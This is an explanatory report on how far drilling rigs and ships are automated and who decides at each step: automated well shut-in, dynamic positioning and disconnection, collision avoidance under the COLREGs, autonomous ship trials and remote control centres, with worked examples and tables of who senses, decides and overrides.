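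The service company usually runs the choke, the driller runs the pumps, and both follow a table agreed with the oil company. Dow (2016), in *MPD and Well Control*, shows one with three responses to a suspected kick: carry on, carry on with caution while confirming it, or stop and secure the well. He also describes an offshore exploration well where the crew had the table, the planning and an automated system, but discovered only during a live event how each person involved interpreted their role.

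### Closing the well

In 2013, John-Morten Godhavn told an industry conference that well control was still a manual process with limited instruments (Mazerov, *Automatic well control system designed to remove guesswork in kick detection*). Six years later, the Aberdeen company Safe Influx completed a field trial of automatic shut-in on a land rig (Net Zero Technology Centre, *Safe Influx achieves a successful field trial of Automated Well Control technology*, 2019). The Centre's predecessor helped to fund the trial.

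During drilling, the main sign of a kick is that more mud comes out of the well than goes in. If the pumps deliver 2,000 litres a minute, a 5% error in the outflow meter is 100 litres a minute, as much as a small kick adds. JPT's *Smart Kick Detection* explains that drillers need different detection methods while adding pipe or moving it in and out of the hole. An oil company, a rig contractor and an equipment supplier together built the detection system it describes, as a first step towards automating the response to a kick.

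When the Safe Influx system detects a kick (an unwanted inflow of fluid into the well), it raises the drill string so that no thick pipe joint blocks the rams of the blowout preventer, the stack of large valves on top of the well. It then stops the top drive and the pumps and closes the blowout preventer. According to Atchison and Dunphy (2024), in *Engineering, simulator testing help to integrate automated well control into rig control*, the driller does not have to approve any of these steps but can interrupt them with an emergency stop or by switching the system off. The oil company and the drilling contractor agree on how large an inflow should trigger the system, and the driller enters the figure.

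Speed matters because a kick grows until someone closes the well. At an inflow of 200 litres a minute, closing the well after one minute instead of five lets in 200 litres instead of 1,000. The developers say that in simulator comparisons with real drillers, their system typically let in 10 to 20% as much fluid as the drillers did. This is plausible, but the developers sell the system, and drillers on a simulator may behave differently from a crew working at night.

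A system with many false alarms can still be worth having. Suppose only one alarm in ten is real and each false one stops drilling for two hours. Ten alarms then cause 18 hours of needless stoppage but catch one kick early, which is worthwhile if a late response would lose several days. However, the crew experiences nine interruptions, and the driller can switch the system off.

Atchison and Dunphy, who work for Safe Influx and its engineering partner, connected the system to controls made by NOV, a rig-equipment maker, first on a simulator and then on a test rig in Texas. They acknowledge that the complete system has no certified safety integrity level (a standard measure of how reliably a protective function works) yet, because certified rig equipment was not available.

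Safe Influx has also tested its system with managed pressure drilling. In that trial, Weatherford's equipment handled any inflow within agreed limits and signalled for an automatic shut-in beyond them, according to Oilfield Technology's *Rig trial of integration of MPD and automated well control technology completed*. One machine therefore triggers the handover to another, and at least the kind of question that Dow's crew faced during the event is settled in advance.

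### Three companies on one rig

Besides the oil company and the drilling contractor, which owns the rig, there are service companies that bring the steering tools, the mud or the choke. Each company may now also bring software, and each has limits to protect. For the speed of the pipe, the result is roughly

v = min(v_driller, v_well, v_machine)

The pipe moves at the lowest of three speeds: the one the driller requests, the maximum allowed by the well's pressure, and the machinery's own maximum. Any of these can slow the pipe, but raising one can't push the speed above the other two. Much like the rule that anyone can stop a crane, this works as long as slower is safer. It works badly when the crew has to act fast, for example to keep the pipe from sticking.

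Fox recommends deciding before work begins who has control and how the crew will know that the automation is active. A single indicator on the screen can show that the automation is active, but deciding who has control requires agreement between companies with different interests. The oil company often pays for the rig by the day, so it wants speed, while the contractor has to repair the top drive if it is damaged.

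One response is to buy more of the software from a single supplier. Halliburton supplied the steering for the Guyana well, and the Norwegian company Sekal supplied the rig automation. NS Energy's *Halliburton deploys LOGIX platform Eni deepwater well Indonesia* reports that Halliburton bought Sekal in April 2026. Having one owner should make it easier to stop the two systems from working against each other. It also gives one supplier influence over both the path of the well and the machines that drill it, even though another company owns the rig.

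### Drillships and disconnection

In deep water, the rig may be a ship held above the well by dynamic positioning instead of anchors. A computer compares the ship's measured position and heading with their targets and continuously adjusts the thrusters, while an operator on the bridge supervises. A riser, a wide pipe that carries the returning mud, connects the ship to the blowout preventer on the seabed.

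If the ship loses power, it drifts away from the well, and if the computer receives wrong position data, the thrusters may push it away. In either case the riser tilts and stretches, which can damage the wellhead. Crews therefore set circular limits around the well. At the yellow limit, the driller stops normal work and prepares to disconnect. At the red limit, the driller, or on some rigs the bridge, presses a button that starts an automatic sequence to cut the pipe, close the well and release the riser.

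The red limit has to leave enough time for this sequence:

x_red = x_max − vt

Here x_max is the greatest offset the equipment can withstand, v is the drift speed and t is the time the disconnect sequence takes. Suppose the equipment can withstand an offset of 8% of the water depth, the ship drifts at 0.6 metres a second and disconnecting takes 50 seconds. The ship then moves 30 metres while disconnecting. In 1,500 metres of water, the maximum offset is 120 metres and the red limit is 90. In 300 metres of water, the maximum is only 24 metres, so the crew would be too late even if they pressed the button as soon as the drift began. Such a ship needs a faster sequence, or has to disconnect in advance when the weather worsens.

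Disconnecting is a fallback, but it is dangerous because it replaces the mud in the riser with lighter seawater. If seawater replaced the mud in 1,500 of the 3,000 metres in the earlier example, the pressure in the well would fall by about 70 bar to 371 bar, far below the 430 bar in the rock. Only the closed preventer would then stop the well from flowing. People also hesitate to disconnect because doing so needlessly leaves cut pipe in the hole and can delay work by days.

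### Deepwater Horizon

The contractor Transocean operated the Deepwater Horizon, a floating rig with dynamic positioning, for BP. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas from the Macondo well reached the rig and exploded, killing 11 people. The well had been flowing for much more than half an hour before the crew recognised the kick. They were preparing to leave the well at the time, so an automatic system that worked only during drilling would not have helped.

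The US Coast Guard's 2011 investigation report criticised the divided command on Deepwater Horizon. The installation manager was in charge while the rig was connected to the well, and the master was in charge when it was under way or in an emergency. When the explosions began, authority did not pass immediately to the master, who asked the installation manager for permission to disconnect even though the rig's rules had already put the master in charge.

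The disconnect button did not release the rig when a crew member pressed it, probably because the explosions had damaged the cables to the seabed. If the preventer lost power, communication and hydraulic pressure from the rig, an automatic backup was supposed to cut the pipe and seal the well. Investigators disagreed about whether its blades closed that night or two days later, after a remotely operated vehicle intervened. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded in 2014 that they probably closed that night, despite faulty wiring and a flat battery in the controls. But the pipe had buckled and lay off centre, and the blades failed to seal the well.

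The Coast Guard also found that people had bypassed gas alarms and automatic shutdown systems. A technician testified that the general alarm no longer sounded automatically because managers did not want false alarms waking the crew at night. A clearer chain of command would not have repaired the cables or straightened the pipe, but it might have saved time before the damage from the explosions became irreversible. Working alarms might also have given people more time.

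### Field results and the 2012 forecast

Most of the recent figures come from companies that sell the technology, sometimes together with a customer.

| Who reports it | Job | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExxonMobil, to Reuters | Two miles of horizontal hole in the Permian | A little over six days | The company's own wells, of which it was the third fastest |
| Halliburton and Eni, in World Oil | Exploration well off Indonesia, with managed pressure, 2026 | Over 15% more efficient | No stated baseline |
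| Corva, through Fox | More than 310 wells up to June 2026 | 10–15% faster drilling and about 20% more horizontal hole per day | Autodrillers under manual management |
| SLB, through Akkaoui | One reservoir section in the Middle East | Drilling rate up 98%, nearly four days saved | An earlier benchmark of 7.5 days |

Exxon's figure is the only one here that an oil company reported itself, and it covers a single well. Oil companies were also partners in the papers on kick detection and drilling advice mentioned above, but those papers are more useful for showing how companies share the work than for measuring gains.

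SLB's numbers are consistent, since almost doubling the drilling rate would cut 7.5 days to about 3.8, but they too describe only one well. The 15% gain in Indonesia is hard to interpret without a baseline, especially for an exploration well. World Oil's *Halliburton, Eni achieve industry-first closed-loop rig automation in deepwater Indonesia* (2026) reports that one system coordinated both drilling and pressure, which is new for the region and perhaps more significant than the gain.

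Corva's figures come from the most wells. But drilling takes up only part of the job, so a faster drilling rate saves a smaller share of the total time. If the bit spends 40% of the time drilling, a 12% faster rate shortens the whole job by only about 4%. The claim of 20% more hole per day must therefore include other savings, such as fewer trips to replace worn equipment, which Corva also reports.

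In 2012, 120 experts, almost a third of them from outside oil and gas, met in Colorado and forecast how drilling would work in 2025. They expected engineers to upload a plan to a system that "automatically delivers a quality wellbore into the best geological location". The system would also install the casing (the steel lining of the well) and the production equipment, while remote experts followed its progress.

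JPT reported in 2021 that de Wardt was beginning to believe the forecast, although others rejected it outright. The prediction about remote experts was coming true ahead of schedule. Automatic well placement arrived in at least some wells at about the forecast date, if the companies' accounts of Guyana and Brazil are accurate. None of the results above includes automatic installation of the casing and production equipment. The experts also expected equipment from different makers to work together, but Akkaoui still lists this as unsolved in 2026.

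The forecast was roughly right about what the best wells could do but much too optimistic about the ordinary rig. A year after the forecast's date, the largest US oil producer had only two automated rigs in a fleet of more than 30.

### Who does what

The usual arrangements are as follows, though contracts and rigs differ.

| Function | Senses | Analyses | Decides | Acts | Can override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
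| Advice from shaker cameras | Cameras | Software | Crew | Crew | Crew |
| Holding weight on the bit | Hook sensor | Autodriller | Autodriller, at a weight set by the driller or remote software | Draw-works | Driller |
| Adding pipe | Machine and crew | Control system | Driller starts the sequence | Robotic arms, slips and top drive | Driller |
| Closed-loop steering | Instruments near the bit | Software | Software, within boundaries agreed by geologists and the directional driller | Steering tool and rig | Driller or directional driller |
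| Limits on pipe speed and pumping | Mostly surface sensors | Model of the well | Software | Draw-works and pumps | Not the driller, who can only choose a safer setting or stop |
| Managed pressure drilling | Flow and pressure meters | Software and service engineer | Software, within an agreed table | Choke | Service engineer; driller can close the well |
| Automatic shut-in | Flow and tank sensors | Software | Software, at an agreed threshold | Rig and blowout preventer | Driller |
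| Dynamic positioning | Satellite, acoustic and motion sensors | Computer | Computer, for a position set by the crew | Thrusters | Bridge operator |
| Emergency disconnection | Position sensors and bridge operator | Bridge operator | Driller or bridge, at the red limit | Blowout preventer and riser connector | Nobody, once the machine has cut the pipe |
| Automatic backup on the seabed | Preventer's own controls | Preventer's own controls | Preventer's own controls | Shear rams | Nobody, once it has triggered; crew can disarm it beforehand |

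## How far is ship navigation automated, and who decides?

A drillship's computer has to keep the ship in one place. On a passage, a computer has to take the ship along a route, which has been routine for decades when nothing is in the way. Other ships make navigation difficult because somebody has to notice them, predict what they will do and work out who should move.

### From a heading to a route

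In simplified form, an autopilot calculates the rudder angle δ as

δ = K₁(ψ_d − ψ) − K₂r

where ψ_d is the heading the officer wants, ψ the actual heading and r the rate of turn. The first term turns the ship towards the wanted heading, and the second eases the rudder before the ship swings past it. With K₁ = 1 and K₂ = 15 seconds, a ship that is 6° off but already turning back at 0.4° a second gets no rudder at all.

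Suppose a ship steers north at 12 knots while a current carries it east at one knot. The autopilot can hold the heading perfectly, and after an hour the ship will still be a mile off its route. Track control corrects for this by using the ship's position as well as its heading. A common method is to aim at a point on the route some distance ahead:

ψ_d = ψ_route − arctan(e/L)

Here e is how far the ship is to the right of its route, and L is the distance along the route to the point ahead. If L is half a mile and e is a tenth of a mile, the ship steers 11° to the left of the route's direction. It needs only about 5° to cancel the current, so it would settle nearly 80 metres off the route. Designers remove this error with a correction that keeps growing until the ship is back on the route.

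The officer chooses the heading when using an autopilot and approves the route when using track control. Neither system accounts for traffic, so track control will follow the route even if it leads into an anchored ship.

Radar sets have long calculated how close another ship will come. Newer systems add cameras and suggest a manoeuvre, and the most automated ones also carry it out. According to People's Daily Online's *Smart vessels revolutionize port operations across China*, Chinese bulk carriers, tankers and container ships now use decision-support systems at scale. The term "decision support" can cover saving fuel as well as avoiding collisions.

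### Different levels on one ship

The IMO's MASS Code has four navigation functions: planning the voyage, knowing what is around the ship, avoiding collision and grounding, and carrying out the route. They give people very different amounts of time to decide. A master can spend an hour checking a voyage plan, so requiring the master's approval works well for planning. The software company ZeroNorth has an AI agent that drafts voyage plans, exchanges messages with the master and revises the plans as conditions change, according to Ship & Bunker's *ZeroNorth Launches Agent AI System for Maritime Operations*. A ship could follow such a plan with an ordinary autopilot and an officer keeping lookout.

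The Norwegian container ship Yara Birkeland had a more unusual mix, with manoeuvring much more automated than lookout. About two years after the ship's christening, Yara, the fertiliser company that owns the cargo, said it could leave the quay, sail its route and dock by itself while a navigator on board watched. People still moored it by hand, and Yara had not yet begun testing the AI system that would recognise other ships and obstacles and decide how to respond to them.

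### Working out a crossing

Suppose a ship, which officers would call "own ship", is heading north at 12 knots. Another ship is 6 nautical miles to the east and 6.5 to the north, heading west at 12 knots. Its position relative to own ship is r = (6, 6.5), with east first and north second. Its velocity relative to own ship is

v = (−12, 0) − (0, 12) = (−12, −12)

The ships are closest after

t = −(r · v)/|v|² = 150/288 ≈ 0.52 hours

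or about 31 minutes. By then the other ship is at r + vt = (−0.25, 0.25), which is 0.35 miles away. It has crossed half a mile ahead of own ship's bow just over a minute earlier.

From the bridge, the other ship's bearing changes by only about two degrees in the first 15 minutes, and a nearly constant bearing is the traditional warning of a collision. The margin of 0.35 miles is also small, since the two ships would collide if the other were just under one knot slower.

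The international collision regulations, known as the COLREGs, require own ship to give way because the other ship is on its starboard side. They also tell it to avoid crossing ahead of the other ship if it can. After ten minutes, with the ships six miles apart, own ship's main choices are these:

| Action at minute 10 | Closest approach |
|---|---|
| Carry on | 0.35 miles |
| Turn 30° to starboard | 1.9 miles |
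| Slow to 8 knots | 1.5 miles |
| Turn 30° to port | 1.2 miles |

These figures assume that the ship turns or slows at once, which no large ship can do. Software that checked only whether the ships would stay at least a mile apart would accept the turn to port, even though it takes own ship across the other's bow. If the other ship's officer then tried to help in the natural way, by turning 30° to starboard, the closest approach would fall back to 0.35 miles. Most officers would probably turn own ship to starboard instead, which takes it behind the other ship.

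### Advice, approval and autonomy in the same crossing

An advisory system would display the closest approach, mark own ship as the one that must give way and suggest a heading of 030°. The officer checks that the water to starboard is deep and clear, then changes the heading. If the officer misses the advice, own ship continues north and the other ship passes half a mile ahead, unless the other ship's officer takes avoiding action first.

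A system that needs approval prepares the same turn and waits. If the officer approves it at minute 19 instead of minute 10, the 30° turn leaves only 1.2 miles, and own ship would need to turn about 40° to leave 1.5 miles. The software therefore has to keep updating its proposal, and an approval should count only for the version the officer saw.

An autonomous system turns at minute 10 without human approval. It keeps tracking the other ship in case that ship also manoeuvres, and after about 17 minutes it can start returning to the route. The detour adds roughly four minutes. If the situation goes beyond what the system was designed to handle, it has to call a person or enter a fallback state.

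In *Learning to Swim*, Ugé and Hochgeschurz describe a 2021 design that combines the last two arrangements. The goal of the German project B ZERO was a ship's bridge that could run for eight hours with no one on watch, though with a crew still on board. Its automatic officer of the watch is meant to normally avoid close encounters by itself. It calls a human officer if its ship must give way and the closest approach is at most 1.5 miles and no more than 12 minutes away. In the example, it would call at minute 19, when the ships are 3.4 miles apart.

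The officer comes to the bridge, reviews the situation and the proposed manoeuvres, and either picks one, which leaves the machine in control, or takes over the watch. The officer must take over when the wind reaches force 8, when the radar or steering gear fails, and 12 minutes before the ship enters an area that the voyage plan marks as unsuitable for autonomy. The same applies if automatic heading or track control fails, because the autonomous system depends on them.

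The B ZERO system calls the officer 12 minutes before the ships pass each other, which may be too late if the officer is asleep. Rødseth and colleagues allow 20 minutes for a sleeping crew, so by that estimate the officer would be ready about eight minutes after the ships had passed. If the other ship has to give way, the system calls at 15 minutes, presumably because the officer also needs time to see whether it does.

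### Why the collision regulations are hard to program

The crossing above looks easy to program because the example omits most of what an officer has to find out. The COLREGs require a lookout "by sight and hearing" as well as by all other suitable means, and crews must use lights, shapes and sounds for much of the signalling the rules require. One short blast of the horn means a ship is turning to starboard, and five or more mean its officer doubts that the other ship is doing enough to avoid a collision. A microphone can pick up the blasts, but the software also has to work out which ship sounded them.

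The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) reports that most autonomous navigation systems cannot yet evaluate sound signals or calls over VHF, the short-range radio ships use to talk to each other. The MASS Code adopts the COLREGs by reference and requires the navigation system to monitor everything necessary for safe navigation, but it has no specific standard for evaluating sound signals or VHF calls.

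The type of vessel also matters. A ship on own ship's port side would normally have to give way, but if it is trawling, own ship must give way instead. Radar does not show whether a vessel is trawling, but the lights or shapes it displays do. The vessel may also report that it is fishing over AIS, the system by which ships broadcast their identity and position, if someone on board has entered this correctly.

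Ugé and Hochgeschurz point out that the rules on giving way depend on whether the ships are in sight of each other, and that automated ships must follow these rules even if their sensors cope better with fog than human eyes do. When two ships cannot see each other in restricted visibility, neither has the right to hold its course, and both must act if they are getting too close. With visibility of two miles, the ships in the example would sight each other only about seven minutes before their closest approach. Own ship's software would have to switch rules at that point, and determine whether a faint shape on an infrared camera counts as "in sight".

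Several of the most important requirements are not expressed as numbers. Ships must take avoiding action "in ample time", with due regard to good seamanship, and any change of course should be large enough to be noticeable from the other ship. The B ZERO project tried to put numbers on part of this, using 1.5 miles and 12 minutes. Its designers let the master adjust many of the system's limits, since what is critical depends on the type of ship and its crew. This is sensible, but it means that the master makes some of the seamanship judgments in advance, when setting the limits.

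Good seamanship often means departing from the standard response. For example, a 30° turn can bring heavy waves onto the ship's side and make it roll dangerously, so an officer might slow down instead. The Norwegian Tu.no article *12 grunner til at sjøfolk har lav tillit til selvkjørende skip* describes a study by Asbjørn Lein Aalberg and Trond Kongsvik of written answers from 1,009 captains and mates. One respondent did not want to meet an autonomous ship in waves over four metres unless it kept to a bad-weather route as crews do. This complaint is partly about predictability, because officers anticipate what other ships will do by considering what they would do themselves.

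The rules for crossing ships are also written for two ships at a time. If a third ship were two miles to the east of own ship at minute 10, on the same course and speed, the 30° turn to starboard would avoid the first ship but bring own ship within about half a mile of the third. Slowing to 8 knots would work better. With more ships, there may be no action that is correct for every pair, in which case officers have to compromise.

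Two officers sometimes agree by radio to pass in a way that the rules would not suggest, for instance because one ship is about to turn into a harbour. A machine would have to understand speech despite accents and noise, be sure which ship is speaking and judge whether the proposal is safe. Britain's maritime authority has long warned crews about using VHF radio to avoid collisions, because officers misunderstand each other or talk to the wrong ship. A machine that never negotiated would therefore avoid some accidents, but other ships would still call it and expect an answer.

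Engineers can avoid many of these problems by limiting where the system works. B ZERO excludes shallow water, heavy traffic and areas where a shore station manages the traffic. In the open sea, most encounters are simple enough for software to handle, and software does not get tired on night watches. But people must still navigate harbours and busy straits, so the system can relieve the officer for much of an ocean voyage but very little of a short coastal one.

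### Crewed ships with autonomous functions

Most of the best-known autonomous cargo ships sail on short coastal routes. The original plan for the Yara Birkeland, as gCaptain reported it, was for people to operate the ship on board from 2018 and remotely from 2019, and for it to be fully autonomous in 2020. The ship did not enter commercial service until 2022. In March 2023 it made what Yara calls its first fully autonomous voyage, under human supervision, on an 11-nautical-mile route.

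Kongsberg, which supplied the technology, says the ship started with a crew of five and later had three. It says there were always people on the bridge because the law requires it. Yara's interface manager for the ship says that robust technical solutions took longer to develop than expected, and that the lack of regulations made approval difficult. Yara later expected the ship to be close to finishing its autonomy trial by early 2026, more than a year late.

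By mid-2026 the chief engineer had moved ashore. The engineer also covers the Marit and the Therese, two electric ships that the grocery company ASKO uses on the Oslofjord. According to Kongsberg Maritime, the desk ashore is for power management, ballast water and deck machinery, so it does not replace anyone on the bridge. WorkBoat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports that each ship still had a bridge team aboard when a trial with all three began in February.

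Around June, the Marit had two people on board who could take control while the ship awaited final approval, according to SINTEF's *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*. The project partners next want approval to move the navigator ashore, and then the captain. All three ships carry real cargo, but at that point none was in routine uncrewed service.

The Chinese container ship Zhi Fei has worked between Qingdao and Dongjiakou since April 2022. Its crew can navigate it, operators ashore can control it remotely, or it can navigate itself. On 21 February 2026 it docked autonomously for the first time, and suction pads on the quay secured it in 30 seconds, according to The Maritime Executive's *Chinese Ship Completes First Autonomous Docking and Cargo Handling* (2026). The ship's operator, Navigation Brilliance, reports that it carried more than 80,800 standard containers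 on 353 voyages in 2025. That is about 229 per voyage on a ship with room for 300, so it does ordinary commercial work.

It is less clear how much of that work the machine does. The company says the ship sails with 30% fewer crew than a conventional one, so it still has a crew. MundoMaritimo's *Portacontenedores eléctrico “Zhi Fei” completa atraque en modo de navegación autónoma* nevertheless calls it uncrewed, and adds that it currently alternates between manual, remote and autonomous modes. MundoMaritimo says the computer-controlled navigation systems have covered more than 50,000 nautical miles, but The Maritime Executive gives the ship's total distance as more than 48,000, so the first figure may also be the total. One source says the systems have made ten million decisions and the other says one million. Neither count is informative without knowing what counts as a decision, since correcting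 the rudder by half a degree might be one.

Japan has gone further in certifying ships for autonomous operation. The Nippon Foundation, a charity, started the MEGURI2040 project in 2020 and wants half of Japan's coastal ships to sail uncrewed by 2040. In trials in early 2022, the project's ships sailed through crowded Tokyo Bay and covered about 750 kilometres from Hokkaido to Ibaraki, with more than 18 hours of uncrewed-style operation, according to Mynavi News' *新造定期内航コンテナ船「げんぶ」、世界初・自動運転レベル4相当での商用運航を開始* (2026).

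Four ships have since received approval for commercial operation. The ferry Olympia Dream Seto began carrying ordinary passengers in December 2025. The Genbu, a 134-metre container ship built for the project, started on its Kobe–Tokyo route on 30 January 2026, after Japan's transport ministry passed it as an autonomous ship. The inspection checks that the sensors and the software that plans evasive routes work properly. *Taking the Lead in Autonomous Navigation* lists the other two as the cargo ship Hokuren Maru No. 2 and the container ship Mikage, which was the last of the four to be approved, on 25 March.

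The project describes these ships as "equivalent to Level 4", borrowing the car industry's term for a system that needs no human intervention in certain areas or conditions. *Taking the Lead in Autonomous Navigation* says they may operate "without any human pilots under certain conditions". This describes the navigation, and people may still be on board. The head of the company that manages the Genbu calls its technology a partner that will support seafarers, which suggests that the ship still carries them. The Genbu's docking for journalists in Tokyo on 27 March was a demonstration, and its weekly cargo work is routine, but neither is evidence of routine uncrewed service.

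Supporters expect automation to reduce accidents, and the same article attributes about 80% of maritime accidents to human error. Even if that figure is right, automation would not necessarily prevent 80% of accidents, because crews also prevent an uncounted number by correcting machines and each other.

### A vessel with nobody on board

The clearest case of regular uncrewed work is Reach Remote 1, a much smaller vessel, 24 metres long, which the Norwegian company Reach Subsea owns and uses to survey and inspect the seabed. In March 2026 the oil company Equinor ordered two more jobs, monitoring the gas reservoir at the Troll field and inspecting equipment on the seabed with an underwater robot. Marine Technology News' *Reach Subsea Secures Equinor Contracts for Uncrewed Vessel Operations* (2026) reports that these jobs and an earlier contract were due to fill most of the vessel's capacity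 from April to September.

This is paid work for a customer. The company says the vessel has already completed several offshore jobs, some inside the safety zones around offshore installations, according to Baird Maritime's *Reach Subsea awarded two contracts for uncrewed vessel operations in Norway*. Fenstad (2026), in *Reach måtte bevise at de hadde kontroll uten folk om bord*, reports that the first two uncrewed Reach vessels were sailing by May, one in the North Sea and one in Australian waters. A vice president of the business told Fenstad that it had to convince the authorities its control was at least as good as on a crewed vessel.

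SINTEF describes Reach Remote 1, which has nobody on board, as remotely operated, so it relies on people ashore for navigation. The Genbu has more autonomy but apparently keeps its crew. A small survey vessel like Reach Remote 1 is also much easier to leave uncrewed than a container ship like the Genbu, because it carries no cargo and rarely has to come alongside a quay.

### Assistants for ordinary ships

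Shipowners can also buy autonomous navigation as an assistant for a normally crewed ship. In December 2025, the classification society ABS certified a Chinese system after tests on a real ship, which included navigating under human supervision. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China's autonomous navigation system certified by American Bureau of Shipping* (2025), the system's reliability, safety and intelligence "meet leading international standards". But eight months later, ABS's vice president for technology wrote in *MASS Momentum* that more autonomy is not always better and that the industry lacks a common benchmark for evaluating autonomous navigation (Kei, 2026). The certificate is therefore evidence that the system passed ABS's tests, but it doesn't show how the system ranks against others.

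Some owners may want these assistants mainly to save fuel. In August 2026, the Japanese classification society ClassNK joined a project to measure how much fuel Samsung Heavy Industries' autonomous navigation system saves on a commercial ship of the Taiwanese line Evergreen, according to MarineLink's *MoU Signed to Verify Emissions Reduction Through AI-Based Voyage Optimization* (2026). Fuel savings are much easier to measure than avoided collisions, because a ship burns fuel every day but may sail for years without a collision even with a poor assistant.

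Inland shipping is at an earlier stage. The Maritime Executive's *Rotterdam Demonstration Marks Milestone in Autonomous Inland Shipping* reports that a container vessel navigated through the port of Rotterdam, where a skipper has little room to turn and less time to correct a mistake than an officer at sea.

### Who does what

Most merchant ships use only the functions in the first few rows, and the others depend heavily on the ship and its permits.

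| Function | Senses | Analyses | Decides | Acts | Can override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the voyage | Weather, chart and ship data | Software and officer | Master | Officer loads the route | Master |
| Holding a heading | Compass | Autopilot | Officer sets the heading | Rudder | Officer |
| Following a route | Satellite positioning and compass | Track control | Track control, along the approved route | Rudder | Officer |
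| Keeping a lookout | Officer, radar, AIS and cameras | Officer, with software | Officer | Officer signals, manoeuvres or calls the master | Master |
| Collision-avoidance advice | Radar, AIS and cameras | Software | Officer | Officer, usually through the autopilot | Officer |
| Avoidance after approval | Radar, AIS and cameras | Software | Officer | Track control | Officer |
| Autonomous avoidance | Radar, AIS and cameras | Software | Software, within its operational design domain | Steering and engines | Officer on board or operator ashore |
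| Agreeing on a manoeuvre by radio | Officers of both ships | Officers of both ships | Officers of both ships | Each ship, on its officer's command | Either master |
| Automatic docking | Position and distance sensors | Software | Software, while a navigator watches | Thrusters | Navigator |
| Mooring | Crew | Crew | Crew | Crew, or suction pads at a few berths | Crew |
| Remotely operated survey vessel | Cameras, radar and other sensors | Operator ashore, with software | Operator ashore | Vessel | Operator ashore |

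## What changes when the operator controls the machine from a distance?

Remotely operated machines can have any level of automation. People ashore navigate Reach Remote 1, for example, while the control-room staff of an automated container yard mostly deal with exceptions. Staff in one control room may also do several kinds of work. According to *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025), the work of ship control centres ranges from passive monitoring to direct remote control. An international specification, ISO/TS 23860, adds "strategic control", in which the operator gives instructions to a whole fleet. An operator might watch a ship cross open water and then steer it into a berth an hour later, and these tasks require quite different pictures, speed of response and attention.

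### What operators lose and gain

| | Crane desk | Onshore drilling centre | Ship control centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | Depth, the crane's movement, the view from the cab | Sight of the drill floor, talk with the crew | The ship's motion, engine sounds, the view from the bridge |
| Gained | Distance from the load, extra camera angles, easier relief | Fewer trips to the rig, specialists who can serve several rigs | No weeks at sea, specialists who can serve several ships |

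In an ordinary quay crane, the cab travels with the trolley, and the operator leans forward to look down at the load. In *Remotely controlled quay cranes*, Holmgren describes how ABB and the Manzanillo terminal in Panama moved the operator in two steps, on what she calls the world's first remotely operated ship-to-shore crane. They first fixed a copy of the ordinary cab, with camera screens added, to the crane's leg. Once that worked, they moved the controls to a desk in the terminal's offices.

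Holmgren, who worked for ABB, says the fixed cabin matched the productivity of a moving one. She also expected fewer back problems, since operators could sit more upright and no longer felt every start and stop. With nobody riding on the trolley, designers could let it accelerate harder. However, her productivity finding is for a fixed cabin on the crane and doesn't prove that operating from an office desk is as productive. The terminal manager mentioned earlier reported that remote cranes were slower.

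A camera picture is flat, so a remote operator has to judge the spreader's height from several pictures or a distance reading. But a camera beside a corner of the spreader can show things an operator in the cab couldn't see. Handing over to another operator is also easier, because the next operator walks to a desk instead of travelling to the crane and climbing it.

When the operator leaves the cab, some of the talk on site disappears. *Next level remote operations* (Henriksson, 2018) reported that more than 100 quay cranes were already under remote operation, and proposed moving the checker, who records the containers, to the office as well. One checker could then serve several cranes. The operator, the checker and the deckman, who oversees work on the ship's deck, would share a live loading plan and need less radio talk. The shared plan should prevent errors such as mishearing a container's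 position, but it is a poor substitute for the deckman's warning that a container has caught on something, so a voice channel is still necessary.

Drilling companies have moved jobs ashore in nearly the opposite order. Terminals started with the crane operator, while drilling companies started with the specialists who interpret data. In a JPT editorial from around the start of 2023, de Wardt lists directional drilling, analyzing measurements from the well and checking surveys among the jobs already moved. He expected logging and cementing to follow, then control of the mud and pressure, then more of the oil company's decisions. The last step would be a remote "geo-driller" who drills the hole with a highly automated system.

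One large drilling service company reported that more than 80% of its jobs had a remote component, but this could mean steering the bit or only checking a survey. Routine work that needed a view of the drill floor, or of the space under it, stayed on the rig. Software also lets engineers ashore understand more than the driller can from the rig's screens. This makes their advice more valuable, but it is also less clear whose judgement should prevail when they and the driller disagree.

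A ship's officer who works remotely loses both the view from the bridge and the feel of the ship. Lynch, in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, notes that remote operators lack the physical cues they would have on board and therefore depend more on technical systems. An officer on the bridge feels the hull slam into waves and may slow down before reading any instrument. An officer in an office gets that warning only if someone has anticipated the need for it and installed a sensor, an alarm or a microphone.

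### Delay and bandwidth

Remote operators see a picture from the past and send a command that arrives in the future. If the picture is t₁ seconds old, the command takes t₂ seconds to arrive and the machine moves at speed v, then by the time the command takes effect the machine has moved

d = v(t₁ + t₂)

beyond the place where the operator saw it. Suppose the picture is 0.2 seconds old and the command takes 0.05 seconds. A trolley travelling at 2 metres a second is then half a metre farther on. To keep the error within 5 centimetres, the operator has to slow the trolley to 0.2 metres a second, which may be one reason why remote cranes take longer to land a container.

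A ship at 12 knots moves about three metres during a half-second delay, which hardly matters on the open sea. Close to the quay it may be moving at 0.2 metres a second, so it travels only 10 centimetres in that time. Ships therefore tolerate delay better than cranes do, but different instruments can have different delays. If a camera picture is one second old and a position report ten seconds old, a ship at 12 knots appears in two places about 55 metres apart. *Study on Competency Requirements for Remote Operators of MASS* (Murai, 2026) includes the ability to combine such information among the skills that remote operators need.

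In drilling, data usually travels slowest through the mud between the bit and the rig, so sending it on to an office adds relatively little delay. In all three industries, control loops that need a fast response should stay on the machine. Fox wants fast drilling controllers on the rig for this reason, and crane sway control would also work badly if every measurement had to go to an office and back.

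Video needs much more network capacity than commands. Eight compressed video streams of 5 megabits a second need 40 megabits a second in total. A 100-byte joystick message sent 50 times a second needs 0.04 megabits a second, a thousandth as much. If the link gets crowded, the system should let the picture deteriorate before it delays a command to stop. IMO's MASS Code requires designers to rank the data in advance, so that the more important data gets through when capacity falls.

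In Port Strategy (2015), ABB's Fredrik Johanson argued that safety-related communication limits how far away a crane operator can sit, because an emergency stop command must always get through quickly. He therefore wanted crane control to stay on the terminal's own network, whose components are all known and whose speed can be guaranteed. He considered it not yet feasible to extend such a network across several terminals or to secure a private fibre between them.

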